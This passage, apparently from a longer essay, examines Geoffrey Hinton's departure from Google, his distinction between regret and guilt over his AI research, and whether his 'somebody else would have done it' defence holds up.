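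A collective protest needs many people, but a resignation can work as a protest only if the person is famous, as Hinton was. He also had very little to lose by resigning because he was rich and about to retire, whereas Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs in mid-career.

Some of the anger at Hinton when he left Google was less fair. The Daily Dot quotes a complaint that he was raising "the very same" concerns that had got Gebru's team squeezed out of the company. Their concerns overlapped on some harms that AI was already causing, but Gebru was not warning that machines would take over. No one has shown that anyone at Google spoke out about a takeover while Hinton privately agreed and stayed silent.

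### Two kinds of regret

When he left Google, Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune (2023)). The regret he expressed then was about misuse by "bad actors".

Hinton gave a more careful answer at a press conference in Stockholm in December 2024. He said he had no guilty regret, meaning regret for doing something he knew at the time he should not do, and that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. But he thought it might be unfortunate that superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected, and added, "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier" (CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024)). He repeated the distinction to Zhao a year later, saying that he had thought AI would be mainly good while he was helping to develop it, and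 that "I wasn't very aware of the risks."

In an earlier report of the same interview, Sun (2025) quotes Hinton as continuing, "and so I don't feel guilty". In Zhao's transcript, he breaks off after "I don't feel" and says a little later that he doesn't feel "that guilty". Sun's tidied version is firmer than what Hinton seems to have said.

The distinction between regret and guilt is sound. If a doctor prescribes a drug that every trial has found safe and the patient dies of an unknown side effect, the doctor will regret the death for years without having done anything wrong. Hinton's case was similar for most of his career. In 1986 his network could do very little, and he had good reasons to expect benefits and no evidence of danger.

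Hinton's statement "I wasn't very aware of the risks" is not true of the period from 2015 on. By then he had said that governments would use AI to terrorize people and that people probably could not control a machine more intelligent than themselves, and he worked on AI for another eight years. He could still deny guilty regret by his own definition, because that requires him to have known that the work was wrong, and he never said it was. He might have thought that the benefits would outweigh the misuse and that later generations would deal with control. But when Bostrom asked him why he was doing the research, he said that "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

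His two categories also leave out negligence. People can be to blame for harm they did not foresee if they should have looked. Hinton compared forecasting to driving in fog, a comparison he repeated to Zhao. A driver who speeds through fog and hits an unseen car has not done wrong on purpose, but the crash is not just bad luck, because the driver chose to go fast without being able to see. Hinton had taught since 2012 that the long-term future of neural networks was invisible, so he had a reason to be careful that most of his colleagues lacked. He came close to admitting this when he said he wished he had thought about safety earlier.

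He still uses the excuse that somebody else would have done the work, though he no longer calls it an excuse. He told Zhao that without him AI might have come a week or two later. Minutes afterwards he said that 20 or 40 years ago perhaps a hundred people were working on such ideas, so each had a reasonable chance of finding a good one. If those hundred had contributed equally over 40 years, losing one would have set the field back by 1% of its work, or nearly five months. Hinton contributed far more than the average member. Nobody knows how long the delay would have been, since others might have found his ideas soon after he did, as often happens in science, but two weeks seems low.

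His regret about the outcome seems as strong as ever. In TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* (4 November 2026), he says humanity might have been "better off never developing it". He had said much the same on the New Yorker Radio Hour three years earlier, when he compared AI to fossil fuels. Later in November 2026, he discussed a choice rather like his own at Google in Kennedy's (2026) *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. He asked whether someone should join a company such as Anthropic, which worries more about safety than its rivals, in the hope that it gets to superintelligence first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow down.

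The argument that somebody else would have done it is much weaker for the warning than for the research. Many people could have trained a better neural network in 2015, but hardly anyone else could have addressed 150 people from industry, government and the press at the Royal Society as the field's leading figure and told them what he told one reporter in conversation.
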